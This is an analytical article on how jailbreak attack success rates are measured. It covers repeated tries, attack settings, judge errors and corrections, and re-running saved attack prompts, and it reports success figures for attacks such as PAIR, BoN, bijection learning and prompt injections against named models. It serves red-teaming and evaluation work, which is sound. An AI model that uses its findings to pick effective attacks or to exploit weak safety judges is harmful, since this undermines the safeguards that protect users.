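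Nguyen and colleagues draw the same lesson from their own repeated requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, they recommend that testers collect one response to each unaltered request, and then as many responses as the attack gets. The difference between those two baselines is the effect of extra tries, and any further gain comes from the attack. They leave open how far repetition brings out behavior that safety training had only made less likely, and how far it produces incoherent text that the judge wrongly counts as a success. The second is possible because the judge can make a mistake on every extra try.

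### The winner can depend on K

Giving every attack the same number of tries makes a comparison fairer, but the tester still has to choose the number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks equal numbers of calls to the target model on 200 requests. On a Llama 3.1 model, the attack TAP led BoN, which keeps trying random variations of the request, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%. If the scores are treated as independent, TAP's early lead is 3.5 standard errors and BoN's later lead is 1.9, so the evidence that BoN catches up is much stronger than the evidence that it overtakes TAP.

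Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar crossover on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack that was behind after one try was ahead by the fifteenth. They explain it with a model in which the chance of success varies from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the ASR is then approximately

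1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant, and α depends on how many requests have almost no chance of success. If there are many, α is small and the ASR climbs slowly. An attack with a larger α will eventually overtake one with a smaller α, even if its one-try rate is lower. When α is 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded by a factor of 2.5. Testers can sometimes predict the ASR without running the full number of tries. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

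Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also differ in how much computation they use. In *Fair ASR*, the attack ReNeLLM averaged a 98.7% success rate across five target models with only about four target calls per request, but it made many extra calls to a second model that rewrites the requests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted all the computation an attack uses, including the attacker's own models. On one version of the open model Tulu 3, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten queries, and JailBroken on 67%. Each figure is an average over ten runs with a margin of 2 points. But JailBroken needed about half as much computation to reach a 50% success rate, 41 trillion operations per request compared with PAIR's 80 trillion. PAIR is therefore the better attack when queries are limited, though JailBroken may be better when computing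 power is limited.

Few developers publish enough data to compare models across different numbers of attempts. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta reported no results for repeated attempts.

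### Nine settings of one attack and 36 of another

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied the choice of settings. They ran PAIR at nine settings, combining three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. They also ran bijection learning, an attack that encodes requests, at 36 combinations of two parameters. They used the same 100 requests for both attacks and the same classifier to judge the responses.

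They propose two measures to report alongside the best score. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is the fraction by which the average setting falls short of the best one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means all settings did equally well, and a value near 1 means only one or a few worked. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

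| Attack | Target model | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

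Maple and colleagues argue that reporting only the best score doesn't show how the attack usually performs and leaves out requests that succeed only under other settings. On Mistral, the best score for bijection learning is five times the mean.

However, the mean depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. PAIR's mean includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds and so had fewer tries. Counting only the three-round settings raises the mean on Mistral to 59% and lowers the VSM from 0.43 to 0.14, so most of the apparent sensitivity to settings came from the extra rounds.

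One of the two bijection parameters is the number of letters that the encoding leaves unchanged. On Mistral, the six settings that leave all 26 letters unchanged scored between 49% and 81%, while the other 30 averaged 6% and none scored above 28%. If the paper describes this parameter correctly, the winning setting doesn't encode the request at all. Its 81% may mostly reflect how readily Mistral answers ordinary requests. Testing the unaltered requests would check this.

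### Choosing and scoring on the same requests

Maple and colleagues report each best setting's score on the same 100 requests that they used to identify it. The definitions of ASR that Chouldechova and colleagues collect make clear why this matters. Write r_s for the true rate of setting s and m_s for its measured rate. A tester who wants to know what the best setting can do on new requests is interested in

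max over s of r_s

The score of the best setting on the requests that selected it is an estimate of something else:

average over repeated tests of (max over s of m_s)

As with the top-ranked attack, the second quantity is at least as large as the first, and the gap is wider when the competitors are close. For bijection learning on Mistral, the top two settings scored 81% and 80%, and the third scored 70%. Choosing the highest score adds about 2 points on average if the top two settings are equally good and the rest are well behind. It would have added about 8 if all 36 had been equally good. Both figures hold if the errors are independent.

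PAIR's three templates scored 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral after three rounds. If all three had a true rate of 59%, the highest score would average about 63%, and scores this spread out would occur about 4% of the time. The top template also came first on Qwen3-0.6B. That template is therefore probably better than the other two, though shrinkage would lower its 69% estimate part of the way toward 59%.

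Testers can avoid the problem by choosing settings on different requests from the ones they use for scoring. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compared attack settings on about 15 development requests, roughly one for each type of hazard, and kept those with the highest ASRs across the models it tried. With so few requests, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 points on each model, so it may sometimes have kept the wrong setting. But because the chosen settings are scored on other requests, luck in the selection doesn't inflate their scores. The benchmark also bars testing a model that helped to create or tune the attacks. It discovered an overlap only after running the tests, and kept both the model and the attack. The next version will check for overlaps beforehand.

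### Whether different settings reach different requests

Three tries will usually succeed on more requests than one, even if they all use the same template. This could explain at least part of the gap that Maple and colleagues cite as evidence that PAIR's three templates complement one another. After one round on Mistral, the best template succeeded on 24% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 48%.

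A simple comparison is with three independent draws. If the templates have success rates a, b and c, and success with one says nothing about success with another, the union will be

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

| Target model | Rounds | ASRs of the three templates | Union if independent | Observed union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
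| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

All six observed unions are slightly below the independent figure, so there is no sign that different templates work on different kinds of request. If they had, with no overlap, the union after one round on Mistral would have been 60%.

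They don't rule out a weaker kind, because repeating a single template might succeed less often than independent tries would. If every request were equally hard, a template with a one-round ASR of 20%, the average of the three on Mistral, would succeed at least once in three runs on 49% of requests. If half the requests had a 40% chance of success and the other half had none, three runs would reach only 39%. Repetition alone would explain the observed 48% in the first case, but in the second, using different templates would have added 9 points.

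To find out which is closer to the truth, testers could run one template three times on the same requests and compare the union of its successes with that of the three different templates. Ideally they would repeat this for each template, since one may be stronger than the others. The three runs would differ, at least in versions of PAIR like the one Ehghaghi and colleagues used, where the attacking model samples its text at random. If three runs of one template also reach about 48%, the templates' apparent complementarity is just the effect of extra tries.

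For bijection learning, successes at different settings overlap much more. If they were independent, the 36 measured rates would give a union of 64% on Llama 3.1-8B. The observed union is 43%, because the same requests tended to succeed at several settings. That is still 26 points above the best single score, so 36 tries can easily produce a large gap even when many successes coincide.

Union coverage is in effect a best-of-K score, where K is the number of settings. A defender can use it to see which requests have got through at least once. But a ranking that compared one attack's union coverage over 36 settings with another's score at a single setting would repeat the mistake of comparing 392 tries with one.

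The same arithmetic can also show whether an attack does more than repeat itself. Each extra round of PAIR is another try, but the attacker can learn from the last failure. On Mistral, the three templates averaged 59% after three rounds. Three independent tries at their one-round rates would average at most 49%, and less if some requests are harder than others. The 10-point difference suggests that refinement helped, although with 100 requests it is only about two standard errors. On Qwen3-0.6B, both figures are about 67%, so there is no clear evidence that refinement did better than repetition.

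### Attackers choose the best setting too

Maple and colleagues say the strongest counterargument to their proposal is that the best score is the right one to report, because a real attacker will also use whatever works best. They agree that the best score is meaningful but reply that it leaves out the requests that succeed only under other settings.

An attacker who picks the top-scoring setting and uses it on new requests will get its true rate, not its measured rate. The highest true rate among the settings matters for security, but the highest measured rate overstates it because of the winner's curse. In the example of three templates with the same true rate of 59%, a tester would report about 63% for the top scorer, and an attacker who adopted it would get 59%.

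Attackers may also be unable to find the best setting. Maple and colleagues generated 3,600 responses per model to test all 36 settings of bijection learning. Commercial services, as He and colleagues point out, limit how fast people can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. An attacker could instead choose a setting by testing on a freely available model, but it may not work as well on the target. The setting that scored 81% on Mistral scored 37% on Qwen3-0.6B and 1% on Llama 3.1-8B. The best settings for those two models scored 52% and 17%, respectively.

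The objection is stronger for tries. Someone who wants one harmful answer and can ask 392 times needs only one success, so a best-of-392 score describes that threat well. But if one attack had 392 tries and another had one, a higher score for the first doesn't show that it is the better attack.

### Wrong comparisons and noisy ones

Chouldechova and colleagues worry less about sampling error than about validity, meaning whether an ASR measures what people think it measures. The results here support that priority. Allowing fifty tries instead of one raised the ASR of plain requests from 31% to 83%, while picking the luckier of two equally good settings adds about 2 points.

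Sampling error matters more once the comparison is fair. With equal numbers of calls, BoN's final lead over TAP was 4.5 points, and the two best settings of bijection learning were 1 point apart. Chance could easily account for the 1-point difference, and it can't be ruled out for the 4.5-point lead.

Readers often can't tell which problem they are looking at. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their ASRs ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. Nobody can correct the scores afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records of individual attempts. Existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments.

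## When the judge's mistakes choose the winner

A judge that is lenient toward the style of answer one attack produces can put that attack first, even with equal numbers of tries and plenty of requests. Unlike a lucky lead, this one will reappear whenever the tester uses the same judge.

Suppose that ten attacks all have a true success rate of 50%, and that testing gives each score a standard error of 5 points. The judge overrates or underrates each attack by a fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points across attacks. The top score then averages about 61%, and the same attack averages about 55% when re-tested with the same judge. A perfect judge would produce the same two averages if the attacks' true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points. A re-test with the same judge therefore can't show whether the winning attack is stronger or just overrated. Even with unlimited requests,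 the judge's errors would keep the average top score at about 58%.

### Two equally safe systems, 14 points apart

A judge can count a failure as a success, or miss a real success. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes.

Write a for the true rate, counting only real successes, and suppose that each request gets one response. A share a of the responses are real successes, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − a are failures, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

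expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. Their judge is 80% accurate on each system, but the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. The 14-point gap is about two standard errors with 100 requests per system and more than six with 1,000.

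If the error rates are the same for both methods, the judge keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap between them. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other leaves

(TPR − FPR) × (difference in true rates)

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true lead of 10 points is measured, on average, as 6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with these error rates overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. This matters most for strong defenses, because a defense that stopped every attack would still have an expected measured ASR of 30%.

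Error rates differ between methods and targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model with a distinctive way of responding safely. Both a rule-based judge and one based on GPT-4 often mistook its safe responses for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In tests of generation exploitation, the attack with 392 tries, the researchers noticed that their judge was counting responses that contained only special markers and no text, and filtered them out.

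### Many tries collect false positives

False successes add up over many tries, just as real ones do. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes. If its mistakes are independent, an attack that never succeeds would score 1% with one try per request and about 39.5% with 50. In practice, mistakes on the same request are probably related, so the score would rise more slowly. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may be too inaccurate for best-of-50 scoring.

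*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of judges released in March 2026, used human labels to look for this effect. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection that comes with its own judge. They ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and BoN, on four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. BoN made up to 10,000 tries per request. People then labelled responses that an automated judge, a version of StrongREJECT trained for the task, had scored as harmful.

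The labels gave the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really were harmful. Multiplying the reported ASR by precision removes the false positives:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

In the case the audit highlights, BoN had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. Repeating the test with the same judge would probably have put BoN first again.

The correction can be large for other attacks too. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports a StrongREJECT ASR of 36.7% for one pairing of attack and target. After people checked all 65 flagged responses, the ASR fell to 11.7%.

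However, multiplying by precision underestimates an attack's success when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request, because the attack needs only one real success. At a precision of 22%, one flagged response gives a 22% chance of a real success, and ten give a 92% chance if the judge's mistakes are independent. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applied this kind of correction to attacks with repeated sampling. These attacks kept their advantage, and false positives often affected them less than the single-response baseline, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. The audit's researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Both results depend on how independent the judge's mistakes are. If a judge misreads what a request is asking for, ten flagged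 responses to it may all be wrong for the same reason.

An attack that makes many tries per request does not always have a false lead. The risk is highest when many of its successes each depend on a single flagged response out of thousands. A tester can check for this by counting the flagged responses per request.

An attack can also use a judge's scores to guide its search, and might then learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. One of the five attacks in the audit, a variant of GCG, works this way. The researchers found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks' searches went on, and they suggest that the searches were exploiting quirks of the judges. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this is weaker evidence than the BoN result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends using one judge to guide an attack and another to score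 it, where possible.

### Why one audit found judges close to chance

The audit's main finding is that judges do little better than chance. The researchers tested four judges, including HarmBench's own classifier, on 2,746 labelled responses, half of them harmful. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, was worse than chance at separating harmful from harmless responses for one attack and only moderately better than chance for the others.

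Those figures cover only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because having people label the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Every harmless response in the set was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and other judges often make mistakes on the same responses. A judge's accuracy on this set can therefore be much lower than its accuracy on all responses. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that any judge gets right. If a judge is right on half of the other 100, its accuracy is 50% on those hard cases and 95% overall.

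The paper also almost certainly swaps two percentages in its description of the labels. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. Annotators rated responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and the paper reports that each higher rating was less common than the one before. Harmful responses could therefore make up at most three-fifths of the total, which rules out 78%. StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was therefore about 22%.

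A fairly good judge can have a precision of only 22% when real successes are rare. If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%, and one response in 80 is a real success, then among 8,000 responses it will flag 90 of the 100 real successes and 316 of the 7,900 failures, which is a precision of 22%. An attack that makes thousands of tries per request produces many failures for each success, so its precision can be low even if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for every attack. For the same reason, testers can't measure precision on one attack and apply it to another.

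The quality of the labels is less of a concern. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired annotators labelled the other 4,272 after passing a quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95%. The annotators counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. A stricter standard would have made the judge's precision even lower.

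### The same responses scored 53% or 3%

The results differ when the responses people label are not limited to those one judge marked positive. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier, each labelled by three people. One judge was that classifier, and the other three were small chat models instructed to answer yes or no.

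The published figures imply that people labelled about 270 of the responses as harmful, or 45%. From each judge's precision and TPR, it is then possible to work out the ASR that it would have reported:

| Judge | Precision | TPR | Reported ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
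| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The precision correction works well for the classifier, which rarely misses a harmful response, but it makes the error worse for the three chat models. They miss so many real successes that the rates they produce are already far too low, and multiplying by precision can only lower a rate. In general, the correction estimates TPR × a instead of the true success rate, a. Testers who use it on a ranking may rank an attack too low if the judge tends to miss its successes.

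Gao used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters without instruction tuning, so the low TPRs are weak evidence about stronger chat models. The classifier may also have had an advantage on its own validation set, but its 90% accuracy there shows that the audit's near-chance results don't hold for jailbreak responses in general.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on two other sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the methods need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same 27-billion-parameter model for all five. The first set has 400 responses, including refusals. The second has 330, with no refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successes.

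JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2% and FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, in a version that gives a chat model written scoring instructions, was 89.5% and 93.0% accurate. The HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on the first set. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged there were real successes. Because successes were uncommon in that set, a judge that labeled every response a failure would have been 78% accurate.

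JADES's place at the top is uncertain. Its lead over StrongREJECT is about 1.4 standard errors on the first set and 1.2 on the second, if the scores are treated as independent. The first set also comes from the team that developed JADES, so its definition of success may favor JADES. Mu therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both sets. JADES also led on the second set, which came from a rival method's team.

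Judges did much better on the second set than in the audit, and easy cases can't fully explain the gap because the second set contains no refusals. A likely reason is that the audit labelled only one judge's positives, though the models and attacks differed too. The two results are compatible because some judges are accurate on a typical response, but an attack that makes thousands of tries and keeps whatever the judge flags adds far more unusual responses than typical ones to a ranking. Even JADES's false positive rate of 5.8% would produce at least one false success in 50 tries on 95% of failed requests if its mistakes were independent.

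### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

Comparing two judges is cheaper than collecting human labels, and large disagreements show that a ranking depends on the judge, as when the low-resource language attacks fell from first place to last. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Scanners Lie* for Garak, an open-source tool that automatically runs many kinds of attack on a model. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored them with both Garak's built-in judges, most of which follow simple rules, and a chat model, Grok-4.1.

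The researchers called an attack category unstable if the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses, and 22 of the 25 categories were unstable. That threshold is low, since two judges that are each right 93% of the time can disagree on up to 14% of responses. The larger disagreements are stronger evidence. Disagreement exceeded 50% in six categories and reached 97% in one, where the built-in judge agreed with the researchers' reference only 2% of the time. Reversing all its answers would have made it 98% accurate, so it was probably applying the opposite definition of success.

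Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. By that standard, Grok-4.1 was right 89% of the time in the unstable categories and the built-in judges 72%, though the built-in judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. The lead author also labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This supports the overall 17-point difference, but 200 labels across 25 categories are too few to show which judge is better in each one.

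Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges make some of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about several harmful requests and still consistently contradicted the human labels. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

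*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than five. The most accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 in another panel, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. With independent errors, that would have happened on fewer than 0.1% of items.

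A majority vote may therefore not help much. Erez and colleagues combined three chat models and got 88.1% accuracy, slightly below the best one alone. Voting reduces errors that only one judge makes, including any caused by randomness in its answers, but not errors that all the judges make.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

To find out how far a judge distorts a ranking, testers need people to label some of the responses. The labels should include responses that the judge rejected as well as those it flagged, so that they reveal missed successes. Epidemiologists use the same approach to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the judge's error formula for the true rate:

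a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) applied this correction to an attack on a model that takes spoken input. The automated judge gave an ASR of 76.7% over 520 responses. A person labelled 120 responses without knowing which test condition they came from, and judged 99 of them to be successes. The automated judge missed 13 of those 99 and wrongly counted 2 of the 21 failures as successes, so its TPR was 86.9% and its FPR 9.5%. The corrected rate is (76.7 − 9.5) / (86.9 − 9.5), or about 87%. Multiplying the original ASR by the judge's precision would have lowered the estimate to 75%.

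The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, since the TPR and FPR are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the standard error. Write p for the reported ASR, n for the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled successes and failures:

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

For the audio attack, the standard error rises from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the labelled sample, so judging more responses automatically would help very little.

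Using a judge does not always improve the estimate. A tester with a fixed number of human labels could ignore the judge and report the success rate in a random sample of labelled responses. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than this, assuming unlimited automated judgments. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using at all. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%, so human labels alone would give a better estimate for a defense that lets through 5% of attacks.

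Corrected rates can be impossible when they are based on very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, one dataset had only three labelled examples of one of the two classes, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

A ranking needs a separate labelled sample for each method, because the judge's error rates can differ between methods. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same estimated error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so when that difference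 is small, a slight mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's actual rates causes a large error in the comparison.

Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human-labelled average and refines it with the judge's scores on other responses. It relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. This method put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, which is still too much. Fiedler advises testers to weaken their claims when a judge is this unreliable, rather than look for the correction that gives the most favorable answer.

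For best-of-K scores, the labels also have to show whether the attack really succeeded on each request, because error rates for single responses don't describe a procedure that keeps the best of many. Checking for false successes takes fairly little work, since people can read the flagged responses to a request and stop at the first real success. Checking for missed successes takes much more. To confirm that an attack with 392 tries per request failed on 20 requests, people would have to read 7,840 responses.

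## Running successful attack prompts a second time

Testers select individual prompts as well as attack methods by their results. They run a large batch of attack prompts and save the ones that worked, to test the next model or to report a bug. Each saved prompt has been tried once and has worked once. That success is partly luck, because a model usually picks its words with some randomness and can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next.

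Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, half with a 2% chance of success and half with a 20% chance. The tester runs each prompt once, then re-runs the ones that succeeded.

| Prompts | Chance of success | Expected successes on the first run | Expected successes when those are re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 11% on average | 110 | 20.2 |

About 18% of the saved prompts work again, although neither the prompts nor the model has changed. That is still better than the 11% average for the whole batch, because the first run did find the stronger prompts. In general, if p is a prompt's chance of success, the share of saved prompts that should succeed on a re-run is

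(average of p²) / (average of p)

The re-test formula based on reliability gives the same answer. A single run here has a reliability of only 0.08, so the saved prompts keep 8% of their lead over the average on the second run, and their success rate is 11% + 0.08 × (100% − 11%), or about 18%.

### How often saved prompts work again

Real prompts do better than the ones in this example, but many still fail when run again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the 2024 paper that introduced the BoN attack, re-ran successful prompts 100 times each on models of that time. Text prompts produced a harmful response 30% of the time on average, and audio prompts 15%. When the models' randomness was set to its minimum, prompts tended to work either consistently or not at all.

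*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack more recent models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with prompt injections in emails, files and web pages, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The organisers later re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, including the ones those attacks had originally beaten. Many failed the second time, but on the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again.

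That is a high rate for models that had resisted almost every attack. During the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If all the attacks on it had been equally good, only 0.5% of the successful ones would have worked again, so a few must have been far better than the rest. The competition's rules may also have raised the rate. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so they could try it several times before submitting it.

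Even a plain harmful request, with no attack, can get different answers when it is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at several levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) every time. On Llama 3.1, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. All the mismatches came from the 32% of requests that did not get the same label all 20 times, and for those requests a single response differed from the majority label almost a quarter of the time. In all four models, the requests that got more compliance also got less consistent answers, so saved successes come disproportionately from the inconsistent requests.

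### Ten verdicts instead of one

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm tried a stricter definition of attack success. Normally an attack succeeds if a judge model classifies the response as harmful once. Under their rule, this has to happen ten times in a row. They tested four attacks (PAIR, TAP, BoN and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of the judge Llama Guard and five random seeds per attack.

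The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge compared. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of BoN.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that scores based on one verdict are 12 to 24 points too high. That doesn't follow, because demanding ten successes in a row lowers any rate below 100%. If each verdict is independently "harmful" with probability p, the chance of ten in a row is

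p^10

A response that the judge flags 99% of the time passes all ten checks 90% of the time. A response flagged 96% of the time passes all ten 66% of the time, and one flagged 90% of the time does so only 35% of the time. The average would fall this way even if luck had played no part in choosing the responses. PAIR's score fell less than it would have if the judge flagged every response 96% of the time, so some of its responses must have been flagged more reliably than others. For example, the judge might have flagged three-quarters of them every time and the rest 83% of the time.

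To measure regression to the mean cleanly, a tester would send each saved prompt to the target several more times, judge each new response once, and calculate the average success rate. A prompt that succeeds in nine out of ten runs would then count as 0.9, whereas the rule requiring ten successes in a row counts it as 0.

The ten verdicts came from judging the same response ten times, not from running the prompt ten times. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed all randomness from the judge, the score after ten verdicts was exactly the same as after one, so the whole drop came from randomness in the judge rather than in the target model. With the judge's randomness at its highest setting, Crescendo scored 32% after ten verdicts, compared with 86% when the judge had none.

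Larsen found much less of this noise. When a model gave the same response twice, word for word, the judge labelled the two copies differently 0.4% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 3.6% for Qwen 2.5. Most of those responses were refusals, though, which are easier to judge than the output of a jailbreak.

The attacks kept the same order under the stricter rule, which is mildly reassuring, but the rule could have changed it. If every response to an attack had a 90% chance of being flagged, the attack's success rate would fall from 90% to 35%. It would then rank below an attack with half its responses always flagged and half never flagged, which would stay at 50%.

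The evidence for the order is also weak. The main text describes a set of only ten requests, so one changed result moves the ASR by 10 points, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are calculated for 1,000 requests. Ten is more plausible, because the requests came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. Ten requests and five seeds give 50 results, so PAIR's fall from 96% to 80% would be a fall from 48 successes to 40. The appendix's confidence intervals would then be ten times too narrow.

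### The useless patch that seems to work

Regression to the mean is most misleading when a developer changes a model between the two runs. Suppose a developer patches the model and retries the 110 successful prompts from the earlier example, and only 20 still work. The same 82% drop would have happened without the patch, so it isn't evidence that the patch worked.

A patch that halved every prompt's chance of success would look only slightly better than a useless one. About 10 of the 110 prompts would still work, an apparent improvement of 91%, compared with 82% for the useless patch.

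The remedy is to re-run the saved prompts on the unpatched model too, with the same settings and judge. The unpatched model and a model with a useless patch then both score 18%, while a model with the patch that halves the risk scores 9%. The comparison needs several runs per prompt. With one run each, the gap between 18% and 9% is only about two standard errors, but with ten runs each it is more than six.

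Alternatively, the developer can run all 1,000 prompts on the patched model. The original run can then serve as the "before" score, because nobody used its results to choose the prompts. With a useless patch, about 90 of the 890 prompts that failed the first time would now succeed, offsetting the apparent improvement among the 110 that succeeded.

Researchers who study coding agents already use this kind of control. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 75 real software bugs and six attempts at each. They then had it retry all 181 failed attempts, either from scratch or with some record of what had gone wrong. Retries from scratch, which cost about two cents each, fixed 30% of the failures. Retries with a record fixed 35% to 40%, but none of the differences from the 30% figure was statistically significant. Without the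 retries from scratch for comparison, the 35% to 40% would have looked like good evidence that the records helped.

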